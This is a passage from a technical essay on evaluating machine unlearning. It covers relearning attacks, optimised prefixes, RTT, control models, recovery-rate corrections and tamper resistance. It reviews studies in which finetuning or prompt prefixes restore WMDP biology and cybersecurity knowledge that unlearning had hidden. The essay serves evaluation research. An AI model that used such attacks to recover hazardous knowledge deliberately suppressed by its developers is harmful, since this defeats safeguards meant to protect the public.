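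Information about the answers could also, in principle, have reached the prefix from the original model, which can answer many of the questions. Besides using the six questions, the search pushed the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model and used the original model's continuations as target text. However, the optimiser ran the original model only on the prompts it was working with. The prefix therefore can't contain more about the other 1,267 answers than the original model's behaviour on those prompts revealed, and the objective didn't reward storing them.

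A simpler explanation is that the prefix kept RMU's disruption from starting. The search gave extra weight to early tokens to keep the model from detecting the hazardous subject. A single prefix that does this would also help on questions that weren't used to optimise it.

To test the other explanation, Feng and colleagues finetuned a small Llama model on the full WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on this model using seven of the questions. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the accuracy of the base model, which hadn't had this finetuning, from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. The seven questions used to optimise the prefix can explain at most seven of these.

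They take this as support for injection, but it fits elicitation as well. The base model had learned some biology in pretraining and already scored 15 points above chance, so it isn't a control that lacks the content. A prefix that merely improved its handling of multiple-choice questions could also have raised its score. A better test would train the guide on a shuffled answer key. If the prefix then moved the base model towards the shuffled answers, those answers must have come through the prefix, because the base weights can't contain a newly invented key. If accuracy on the true key rose instead, the prefix would be eliciting knowledge the base model already had.

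The gap between multiple-choice and written answers doesn't show whether a prefix supplied the answers either. The prefix helped the RMU model pick the right letter but not write out the answer. It could have done this by supplying the letters or by only partly repairing the model. Łucki and colleagues report that their best-scoring prefixes did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation.

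Their finetuning result is harder to explain by injection. Ten passages from the retain set raised the RMU model to 61.6%, a higher score than the prefix achieved. The passages concerned general biology and were plain text, so they didn't teach the multiple-choice format. A control model would still be useful, but it is hard to see how ten such passages could supply hundreds of answers about other subjects. (Feng and colleagues cite a similar figure, 62.4% after finetuning on five samples, as a result with retain data. In the original table, those five samples come from the forget set.)

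### A budget for the attacker's aids

Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these experiments. The first, minimal information injection, is that an evaluation should put as little new information into the unlearned model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that an evaluation should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions as well as multiple choice. They recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget" for each attack and report leakage in several formats, though they admit that their measures of injected information are rough.

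A budget in bits can do more than discourage bad tests. If the aids can hold at most $b$ bits, then $I(K;T) \le b$, and for an attack with output $O$ the accounting rule gives

$$I(K; W \mid T) \ge I(K; O) - b.$$

Anything the attack recovers beyond $b$ bits must have come with the help of the weights, however the attacker prepared the aids. This bound is useless for the 100-token prefix, which has a budget of 1,500 bits and recovered as little as 350. A 23-token prefix with the same accuracy would recover slightly more than it can hold, which is at most 344 bits. The 100-token prefix would also exceed its budget if it kept that accuracy over 5,500 questions instead of 1,273. Soft tokens could exceed theirs only by producing far more text than any single TOFU answer contains.

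The budget doesn't account for knowledge that the developer meant to keep. A person or model with good general knowledge of biology can answer some WMDP questions by elimination. The extra bits would then come from the weights, but not from forget-set knowledge that survived unlearning. To subtract them, an experimenter needs a control model that has the same general knowledge of biology but never learned the forget set. For WMDP, that would mean pretraining a model on filtered data.

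## How can a test tell hidden content from content taught again?

An experimenter can guard against teaching the content again in two ways. The first is to give the attacker only aids that reveal nothing about the tested facts. For example, training a model on some people's birth years can't teach it other people's birth years. The second is to run the same attack on a control model.

Either precaution can fail, because aids may reveal more than the experimenter realises and a control model may differ from the unlearned one in general ability. The best experiments therefore use aids that should reveal nothing, then check this with a control model.

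### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger published their version of such a test, Retraining on T (RTT), in 2024. They start with independent facts, meaning that someone who knows all but one of them and the rest of the training data still can't guess the last one. They randomly divide the facts into two groups, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. They then train the unlearned model on T, as an attacker would, and test it on V.

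Training on T can't teach the model V, but it can undo an effect that unlearning had on both groups. If unlearning made the model withhold a certain kind of answer, training it to give such answers about T may lead it to give them about V too.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
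| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented names | Finetuning | Some MMLU subjects |

WMDP contains pairs of questions that ask for the same fact in different words, and groups of questions that test one skill with different numbers. A model trained on one of these questions could answer another even if it had kept nothing after unlearning. Deeb and Roger therefore removed the skill questions and every question too similar to another, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They say most of the questions they dropped would have been harmless to keep, but they preferred a filter that was too strict.

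Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth was V. The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on sentences stating the wrong options. The experimenters adjusted each method so that accuracy on questions the model should still answer fell by at most 5%. They applied unlearning to the facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, because unlearning should affect the fact and not just one way of asking for it.

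They then trained on T with six learning rates for up to six epochs and kept the highest accuracy on V. They did this for two choices of V and averaged the results, which leaves an uncertainty of at most about 5.5 percentage points. Their main measure is

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

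The original model gets the same training on T because this may teach any model to handle the question format better.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. (Random Incorrect Answer had lowered accuracy less than the others, so it left less to recover.) For the birthdays, the rate was again high with RMU but below 35% with gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer.

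Stronger unlearning did not change the result for pretrained facts. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Training on T still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years, so even a model that appears to be guessing can hold a lot of recoverable information. The attack also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues published, so the recovery wasn't limited to Deeb and Roger's settings.

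### Trying the test where the answer is known

A test for hidden facts should detect nothing in a model that never had the facts, and should detect them in a model that certainly has them. Deeb and Roger ran both checks, using birthdays as the facts.

For the control, they ran RTT on a model that had never trained on the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V across many settings was 31.2%, or about 49 of 157 questions. Guessing would get 39 right on average, but the best of 20 guessing runs would typically score about 49. T therefore revealed practically nothing about V.

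To get a model that certainly had the facts, they trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to learn to hide particular people's birth years rather than birth years in general. This should make the attack harder, because a model that has learned to withhold single facts may not generalise from T to V. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35% on the forget set and left it at 82% on the retain set. RTT quickly restored accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

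RTT can therefore recover facts learned in finetuning, at least when a model hides them in this artificial way, but its recovery rates on the ordinary birthdays were below 35%. Since no accuracy exceeds 100%, the attacked model got fewer than 35% of those questions right, which is within the uncertainty of the control's 31.2%. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts, because tests with finetuned facts may overestimate how robust a method is. TOFU may have the same problem, since its model also learns the facts in finetuning.

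An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result for birthdays, with RTT recovering the unlearned information. A few invented names in that dataset appeared more than once, with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and RTT could no longer recover most of the information that gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had targeted. They don't explain how a few duplicates could have had so large an effect. A control model might not have exposed the problem, since seeing a name with one birth year doesn't reveal the different year in the test.

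Deeb and Roger ran the control only for birthdays. Llama 3 had learned the other facts in pretraining, so a control for those would have required pretraining another model without them. For three of the four datasets, the claim that the facts are independent therefore depends on how the experimenters chose them. One example is that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975. Anybody who knows that Franco died that year can work this out, and the retain data may well mention Franco's death. MMLU is more open to this objection, because a student who understands a subject can answer many exam questions without having seen them. Some of the recovered answers may therefore come from knowledge that the developer meant to keep. The high rates are still good evidence that these methods hid a lot of information, but they don't measure precisely how much.

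Deeb and Roger also tested RTT on RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make finetuning on such text harder. They split the RepNoise dataset into parts that shared little information and tried an extensive list of learning rates and training lengths. They reached accuracy as high as they got by finetuning the original model. The search over settings is important to the test, but it means RTT requires many finetuning runs.

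RTT can't be used for every kind of content, because it needs facts that can be learned independently. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which they couldn't divide into independent parts because learning half of it helps with the rest.

### What a recovery rate of 88% means

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right, and the recovery rate gives it credit for them. Suppose the original model scores 60% after training on T, and the unlearned model scores 53%. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, so the fair comparison is

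$$\frac{53-25}{60-25} = \frac{28}{35} = 80\%.$$

If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, this corrected figure is the ratio of the number of answers it knows at the two accuracies. At 60% accuracy it knows about 47% of the answers, and at 53% it knows about 37%, which is 80% as many.

The size of the correction depends on the original model's performance. The table shows what a recovery rate of 88% would mean at four levels of that performance, along with the recovery rate that pure guessing would produce.

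| Original model after RTT | Unlearned model after RTT | Recovery above chance | Recovery rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 68% | 63% |
| 60% | 52.8% | 79% | 42% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 83% | 31% |
| 98% | 86.2% | 84% | 26% |

Rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. If the original model scores only 40%, a method that removed everything would still appear to leave 63% of the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger's conclusion still holds after correcting for chance, because even in the first row of the table, over two thirds of the accuracy above chance came back.

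It would be better still to subtract the control model's score instead of 25%:

$$\frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{control}}{\text{original} - \text{control}},$$

where all three models have gone through the same attack. This also removes anything the model could learn from T about the question format or the writer's habits. In the test with deliberately hidden birthdays, the unlearned model's 83%, the control's 31.2% and the original's 98% would give a recovery of about 78%. (The 98% is the original model's accuracy without RTT, so this is only approximate.)

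### Relearning from related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker could bring back forgotten content by finetuning the model on only loosely related text, which they call benign relearning. They tested several kinds of content and checked some of the finetuning texts on a model without the content. The table includes Łucki and colleagues' 2024 relearning result on WMDP for comparison.

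| Content to recover | Attacker's finetuning data | Unlearned model after the attack | Control model after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles of invented books (TOFU) | Questions that name one other book by each author | Over 70% success at best | 0% |
| The second of two paired names | Lists of names that stop at the first | Up to 100% success | 0% |
| Passages from a Harry Potter novel | General facts about the main characters | More overlap with the original text | No increase in overlap |
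| The name "Hermione Granger" | Harry Potter text without her name | Over 70% success at best | None run |
| Written answers to WMDP questions | General paragraphs on the same subjects | 6.2 out of 10, up from 1.27 | None run |
| WMDP multiple choice (Łucki and colleagues) | Five forget-set examples | 62.4%, up from 29.9% | None run |

The TOFU experiment shows why both the control and the number of training steps matter. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten invented authors. They then finetuned it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it for the others. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases at best, when unlearning had been light. Against a model unlearned for 30 steps, it succeeded in 40% of cases after 30 steps of finetuning, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. As a control, they finetuned the same base model, which had never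 been trained on TOFU before, on the same questions. It scored 0% each time.

These percentages are rough because there were only ten authors. But GPT-4 invented the titles, so a model is very unlikely to produce *Le Petit Sultan* by chance. Even one exact title that the attacker didn't supply is good evidence that the weights still held that title.

The model's answers about the same title changed during relearning. After 15 steps it gave a meaningless title, and after 30 it gave the right one. After 48 it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", an imitation of *Promise by the Seine*, the book in the finetuning data. With more training, the new material had begun to displace the forgotten title in the model's answers. A test run only after 48 steps would have missed the correct answer, so a fair comparison needs to test the unlearned model and the control at several points during relearning.

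The experiment with names separates related from unrelated text more clearly. Hu and colleagues finetuned a model on lists of common names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and then made it forget the lists. The attack trained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in 8% of answers after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. It never did so if they had contained the pair only once. In a related comparison, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with English text ending in "Anthony", 20% with women's names, and 9% with gibberish. Gibberish contains no information about which name follows "Anthony", so even the 9% had to come from the weights.

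Finetuning on facts about the characters did not raise the control's overlap with the original Harry Potter passages, which was 0.145 before and 0.141 after. The unlearned models' improvement therefore has to come from content that unlearning had not removed.

A control for "Hermione Granger" would be hard to find, because the pretraining data of Llama 2, the base model, very likely included text about her before Hu and colleagues finetuned it on the novels. The test can partly do without a control, because the attackers removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the data they used to finetune the model in the attack. The name therefore came from the model's weights, though it may have been there since pretraining.

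The WMDP result has the weakest safeguards against teaching the model the content again. GPT-4 wrote the finetuning paragraphs about subjects from 15 WMDP questions. It was then prompted to remove anything that contained an answer, but such a filter can miss partial answers. It is some reassurance that the test had 70 questions, at least 55 of which weren't among those 15. On multiple-choice questions, the unlearned model scored 24.7% before the attack, 25.1% after finetuning on gibberish and 47.8% after finetuning on the relevant English paragraphs. The relevant text was therefore necessary, but this comparison doesn't show whether it reminded the model of biology or taught it some. Distinguishing the two would require a model that had never learned the hazardous material.

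Łucki and colleagues' result is easier to interpret without a control. Five examples from the forget set raised the RMU model's accuracy close to the original model's 64.4%, or to 95% of the original model's accuracy above chance. That is over 400 more correct answers. Even if each example had directly answered ten questions, the five would account for only 50 of them.

The verdict can also depend on the kind of answer, as Hu and colleagues' own test of RMU shows. Relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, against 51.8% for the original model, which restored the model to 86% of the original's margin above chance. Written answers hardly improved, from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10, and mostly repeated a single token. When the experimenters first reset the layer that RMU had disrupted, the written score rose to 4.8, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. Resetting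 the layer requires knowing its position, which is another aid to the attacker. The position contains no biology, so it can't have supplied the knowledge in the improved answers, but a developer who assumes that attackers don't know it is assuming a weaker attacker than the one tested.

### Comparing with a retrained model

The ideal control is a model retrained without the forget set, but hardly anybody can afford to retrain a language model that learned from a large part of the web. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers small enough to retrain. They chose particular images as the forget set rather than a subject, so it was clear which data to leave out when retraining.

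In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then used many unlearning methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The unlearned networks classified about 50% of these pictures correctly, as did a network retrained without them, so by this measure unlearning seemed to have worked. The researchers then finetuned all the networks on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at about 50% for the retrained network but rose to nearly 100% for networks from many unlearning methods.

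The retain set can't have taught the networks to recognise the forgotten pictures. The retrained network had already trained on exactly those images for 300 epochs and still got half of the unusual aeroplanes wrong. Yoon and colleagues state as an ideal that harmless finetuning shouldn't bring the content back in a retrained model, and here Siddiqui and colleagues measured it. Their condition for resistance to relearning is

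$$\text{Acc}_F\big(\text{Attack}(\text{unlearned})\big) \le \text{Acc}_F\big(\text{Attack}(\text{retrained})\big),$$

where $\text{Acc}_F$ is accuracy on forget-set images that the attacker didn't use. They also ran attacks with 10 or 100 forgotten pictures added to the retain set, and the condition still makes sense there, because both networks receive the same pictures.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the choice of forget set. When the set contained typical aeroplanes, the unlearned networks behaved much like the retrained one. A network can learn to recognise a typical aeroplane from the other aeroplanes in its training data, so there is little to forget or recover. An experimenter who used only typical pictures could therefore conclude that a method works when the test could not have shown that it fails.

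Chance would also have been the wrong baseline. The retrained network scored 50% even though no forgotten picture had influenced it. Compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, the same score after unlearning would wrongly suggest that the network had retained information about many of the pictures.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the networks that resisted relearning best were also the ones whose weights had moved furthest from the original model's. They designed new methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, added no resistance to networks that had already gone through unlearning. These results are for small image classifiers and may not hold for large language models, but they show that the recovery Hu and colleagues saw can happen when the attacker's data could not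 supply the content.

*UNO*, which also compares relearning in unlearned and retrained models, got opposite results on two sets of images. The table shows how much the attack changed each unlearned model's share of forgotten images, divided by how much it changed the retrained model's. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recovered the class more readily than a model that had never seen it.

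| Unlearning method | Handwritten digits (forget "1") | Faces (forget male faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | – |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |

On faces, every unlearned model relearned faster than the retrained one, which suggests that the weights still held something about male faces. On digits, every unlearned model relearned more slowly, and *UNO* takes this as a sign that unlearning succeeded. That is too generous, because a model that matched the retrained one would have a ratio of about 1, and 0.27 also differs from that. Rosati and colleagues' unlearned models were also slower to learn their task than models never trained on it. Gradient ascent has the lowest ratio because it ruined the generator, whose output no longer looked like digits.

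Each ratio comes from a single attack and 128 generated images. The published ratios for faces correspond to an increase of 70 male faces among the 128 images for the retrained model and 95 for UNO. Random variation in the generated images is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but another training run could give a different gap, and one run isn't enough to judge that.

### What a controlled success refutes

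Suppose an attack recovers the content from an unlearned model but fails on a suitable control, and the attacker's aids are independent of the content and the weights. By the accounting rule for those aids, the weights must carry information about the content, so a claim of removal in Deeb and Roger's sense is false. If the control is the retrained model and the difference in results is larger than chance variation between runs, a claim of exact unlearning is also false, because exact unlearning would produce the same distribution of models as retraining, and the same attack would then give the same distribution of results on both.

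How strongly a success counts against $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning depends on the number of runs. Let $E$ be the event that accuracy on the forget set exceeds 90% after the attack. With $\delta = 0$,

$$\varepsilon \ge \log\frac{\Pr[E \mid \text{unlearned}]}{\Pr[E \mid \text{retrained}]}.$$

Suppose $E$ happens for all of ten unlearned models and none of ten retrained ones. The 95% confidence limits then put the probability of $E$ above 74% for unlearned models and below 26% for retrained ones, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.05. With a hundred models of each kind and the same pattern, the bound would be about 3.5. RTT needs fewer models because it tests many facts in one model, but its result concerns mutual information, not closeness to a retrained model.

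The same successful attack refutes a claim of inaccessibility only for attackers who could have carried it out. In RTT, that means somebody who can finetune the model, has 628 of the forgotten facts with their correct answers, and can afford several training runs. Hu and colleagues point out that such an attacker doesn't always need the weights, since some companies let customers finetune a model through an online service. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no finetuning can still claim that its users can't reach the content, but it can no longer claim to have removed it.

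## What does it show when every attack fails?

A controlled attack that succeeds can refute a claim of removal, but no number of failed attacks can prove one. Suppose an experimenter tries attacks $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from the class $\mathcal{A}$ that a claim of inaccessibility covers. Then

$$\max_{i\le n}\ \text{Score}(a_i)\ \le\ \sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \text{Score}(a).$$

The best attack result so far doesn't set an upper limit on the most that any permitted attack could extract, no matter how low that result is. For example, every practical attack on an encrypted file with a lost key would fail, even though the file would still contain the message.

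### Why a hundred failures don't give an error rate

If a factory tests 100 light bulbs drawn at random and all of them work, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its bulbs are faulty. 100 failed attacks don't support a similar estimate, because experimenters don't draw attacks at random. They choose the ones they know how to run, which are often variations on one idea, and a real attacker will look for something they left out.

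How much a failure counts for removal depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the content was only hidden. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds}(\text{gone}\mid\text{failure}) = \text{odds}(\text{gone})\times\frac{\Pr[\text{failure}\mid\text{gone}]}{\Pr[\text{failure}\mid\text{hidden}]}.$$

If an attack finds hidden content 80% of the time and always fails when the content is gone, one failure multiplies the odds of removal by 5. Five independent attacks like this would multiply the odds by 3,125 if they all failed, but five variations that fail for the same reason would multiply them only by 5.

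Nobody knows this success rate for a new unlearning method. An experimenter can estimate it by deliberately hiding facts, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays in frozen layers, but the estimate covers only that way of hiding them. The success rate also depends on the attack's settings, and Deeb and Roger's attack on RepNoise might have failed with a less extensive search.

### Four failures with one cause

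Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to 0.00%. Paraphrased inputs and a jailbreak prefix each raised it to only 0.03%. Putting five forget-set examples in the prompt raised it to 0.01%, and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, left it at 0.00%. But further training restored it to 78.21%.

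An evaluator who stopped before the last attack could have reported four different failed attacks. Three of them leave the weights unchanged and the fourth, quantisation, only rounds them, so these failures are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

The successful attack needs its own check, since training on the forget set can reteach the content. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the training data. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the forget set.

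| Training data, relative to the size of the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't teach a model the forgotten abstracts, so most of the 65.7% must come from abilities still in the weights. Those abilities need not include memory of the abstracts, because accuracy on running text presumably counts correctly predicted tokens, and a model with good English predicts many tokens of an abstract it has never read. Gradient ascent had also damaged this general skill. In a run with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model did no better than guessing on a common-sense test. Some of the recovery may therefore be ordinary skill with English and code.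 Comparison with a retrained model would show how much, but retraining a model this large is very expensive.

Xu and colleagues also report what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without general collapse. They used a form of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forget set to 37.8%, and finetuning on half the usual amount of retain data raised it only to 46.9%. But the gradient-ascent model in the table reached only 45.2% with slightly more retain data, and 75.9% with the full amount. If the experimenters had stopped there at 45.2%, they might have called that model irreversible too. In a second run with stronger unlearning, a full-sized set of unrelated text raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%, which is better evidence of resistance. Neither attack used the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore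 performance in their main experiments.

### A new attack on classifiers that resisted older ones

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. They made networks forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, or ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100. Earlier relearning attacks, which finetune the network on a few forgotten pictures, mostly failed. These attacks had some success against only one unlearning method, and the networks it was used on also lost much of their general accuracy.

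Ha and colleagues noticed that many unlearned networks still grouped the forgotten pictures together internally, although their outputs no longer named the class. Their new attack uses this grouping and needs only five pictures per class. The table shows what percentage of the forgotten pictures each network recognised after the attack. Before it, every network recognised less than 9%.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
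|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 11.7% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Random Label | 64.1% | 30.2% |
| Spotter, weak setting | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Spotter, strong setting | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The retrained network had never seen the forgotten class, yet it recognised 58.7% of the pictures after the attack. Its training on the other nine classes was enough for it to tell the tenth apart once the attacker supplied five examples. On CIFAR-10, the results for Boundary Expand, SalUn and DELETE are well above this control, which is good evidence that information remained. Random Label's 64.1% is too close to the control to show much. SalUn's low score on CIFAR-100 isn't reassuring, because unlearning had cut its accuracy on the retained classes to about 23%.

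Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own defence, is trained to scatter the forgotten pictures so that they no longer form a group. In the strong setting, the attack scored only 0.2% against it. The attack would have scored about 58.7% if Spotter had produced a network like the retrained one, so the low score is evidence that Spotter does not match retraining. It is still an excellent result if the aim is inaccessibility against this attack.

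Other attacks might do better. When Ha and colleagues combined Spotter with SalUn, a small group of forgotten pictures stayed together. They acknowledge that examples from this group could partly restore the class, but argue that an attacker with a few random pictures wouldn't know which ones to use. This protects the class only as long as attackers lack that knowledge.

### Predicting one attack from another

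Experimenters could test fewer attacks if results with one kind predicted results with another. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) compared five attacks that change only a model's input with six that change its activations or weights. Success with the second kind could predict success with held-out input attacks, and the estimates were conservative. So if strong finetuning fails, prompts will probably fail too.

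The prediction doesn't work in the other direction, as the Yi-6B experiment shows. Nor does the failure of one attack on the weights show that others would fail. On Ha and colleagues' classifiers, finetuning mostly failed, while a simpler change to the output layer succeeded. Che and colleagues' result is also a pattern among existing methods and attacks. It might not hold for a model trained specifically to resist finetuning, which could still answer a cleverly worded prompt.

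### Gone, hidden or damaged

An attack can score near zero because the content is gone, because the content remains but the attack didn't recover it, or because unlearning damaged the model so badly that it can barely answer or learn anything.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, provide a case where the content is certainly still there. Their method freezes each of the original weight matrices $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it,

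$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. A language model that graded the replies found almost no leakage. Yet anyone who has the addition as a separate file can switch it off and get the original model back, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a practical benefit. A developer can prevent this by publishing only the sum $W'$. But prompts give the same replies either way, so failed prompts can't show whether the original weights are still in the files.

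Damage is clearest in Xu and colleagues' most aggressive run of gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 0.0%, and finetuning on the whole forget set raised it only to 2.1%. An undamaged model should have learned something from training on the forgotten texts themselves, so the failure shows that this model could hardly learn under those settings, not that the content was gone.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran one relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, finetuning each on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows the accuracy of six of these versions on WMDP's biology questions and on general exam questions.

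| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the attack | General questions after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

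The RMU model regained an average of 27.4 percentage points of accuracy across biology and cybersecurity, and the model trained with Adaptive-RMU, a later variant, regained 30.2. The ATU and gradient ascent models regained almost nothing, the first because it had lost no accuracy and the second because it had been left guessing on every subject. Ranking the methods by regained accuracy alone would put both ATU and gradient ascent among the most resistant.

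TRIAGE detects such cases with a measure called Concept Fisher. For a collection of texts $C$ and a weight $\theta_i$, it averages the squared gradient of the loss,

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

and then compares these values before and after unlearning. A large change on ordinary Wikipedia text is a sign of general damage. It was 11–15% for the three attacked models that had collapsed and at most 2.2% for the other eight.

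The change on forget-set text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with regained accuracy across the 11 models ($p = 0.030$). This is weak evidence that the measure predicts whether content will come back, because much of the correlation comes from three models that unlearning had barely changed, which had almost no change in the measure and almost no accuracy to regain. Among the five models that had changed without collapsing, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.3. All five regained at least 97% of the accuracy they had lost on the biology questions, so the differences in regained accuracy mostly reflect how far each method had lowered it. Ataee and Triantafillou don't present a large change as proof of removal, and they tested only one attack strength.

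Xu and colleagues propose another internal measure, the average distance that a model's activations have moved. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, larger distances were associated with poorer recovery. But similar distances don't imply similar recovery in different models. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model with a distance of 40 recovered from 48.4% to 77.0%, while a Llama model with a distance of 34 stayed near zero.

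Severe damage doesn't mean the content is gone, either. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both reduced the scores of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, to chance on every subject. The TRIAGE attack then restored 16.5 points to the model trained with gradient ascent but only 0.3 to the one trained with gradient difference, although their scores had been almost the same before the attack.

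An experimenter can test for damage by teaching the unlearned model something new, such as invented birthdays, with the same amount of training as the attack. If the model learns them as quickly as an undamaged model but still doesn't recover the forgotten facts, damage is an unlikely explanation for the attack's failure. The facts may then be gone, or still present but hidden from this attack.

### Training a model to relearn slowly

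Some developers make slow relearning the goal of unlearning. Tran and Woo note that in ordinary finetuning, a model pretrained on relevant data learns a related task faster than one with random weights. Fast relearning therefore suggests that the forget set still influences the model. They also treat slow relearning as a sign that the influence is gone, and they designed a method to make relearning as slow as possible. At each step, the method raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set and blends the weights with fresh random values.

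Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal when the model has been trained to relearn slowly. In the formula for the odds, slow relearning supports removal only if it is more likely when the content is gone than when it is hidden. If the method works as intended, relearning will be slow in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment had already shown that relearning speed can change greatly while a model's behaviour stays the same.

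The blending may well remove information, since it overwrites part of every weight. But the delay doesn't show how much of it comes from lost information and how much from weights that have become hard to train. The theory doesn't settle this either. The method is meant to raise the upper limit on the delay, but the lower limit is still zero, so a longer delay isn't guaranteed. Tran and Woo also assume that training eventually finds the best weights from any starting point, so in their theory every relearning attack succeeds in the end.

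TAR, a tamper-resistance method from 2024, simulates finetuning attacks during training. If similar attacks fail afterwards, the training achieved its aim, but their failure is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks the developers didn't simulate. It is even weaker evidence that the content was removed, because TAR rewards resistance whether or not the content remains.

Defenders of these methods can reply that delay may be all a developer wants. A claim of inaccessibility can be true even if the weights still contain the content. If recovering it would take more work than training another model on public sources, an attacker gains little from the unlearned one. This is a good reply, but it requires evidence about the fastest possible attack, and experiments give only an upper limit on the time that attack would need. If the fastest attack anyone has tried takes 5,000 steps, an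 untried one might take 50, so the developer's tests can't show that every attacker will need 5,000.

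## Why do results under one definition not carry over to the other?

A model can meet both the removal and inaccessibility definitions, only one, or neither. The table gives an example of each.

| | The attackers can get the content | The attackers can't get the content |
|---|---|---|
| A trace remains in the weights | The RMU model that regained its biology after finetuning on ten harmless passages | A file encrypted with a 128-bit key that the owner destroyed |
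| No trace remains | A model retrained without the WHO's founding year, when the user pastes a page about the WHO into the prompt | The same retrained model, when the user has no such page |

Whether knowledge is inaccessible depends on what the attackers can do. The RMU model meets the inaccessibility definition if they can only ask ordinary questions, and the retrained model stops meeting it as soon as its user finds the page with the information. Neither change affects whether the knowledge was removed, because removal concerns only the weights.

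### Matching outputs without matching weights

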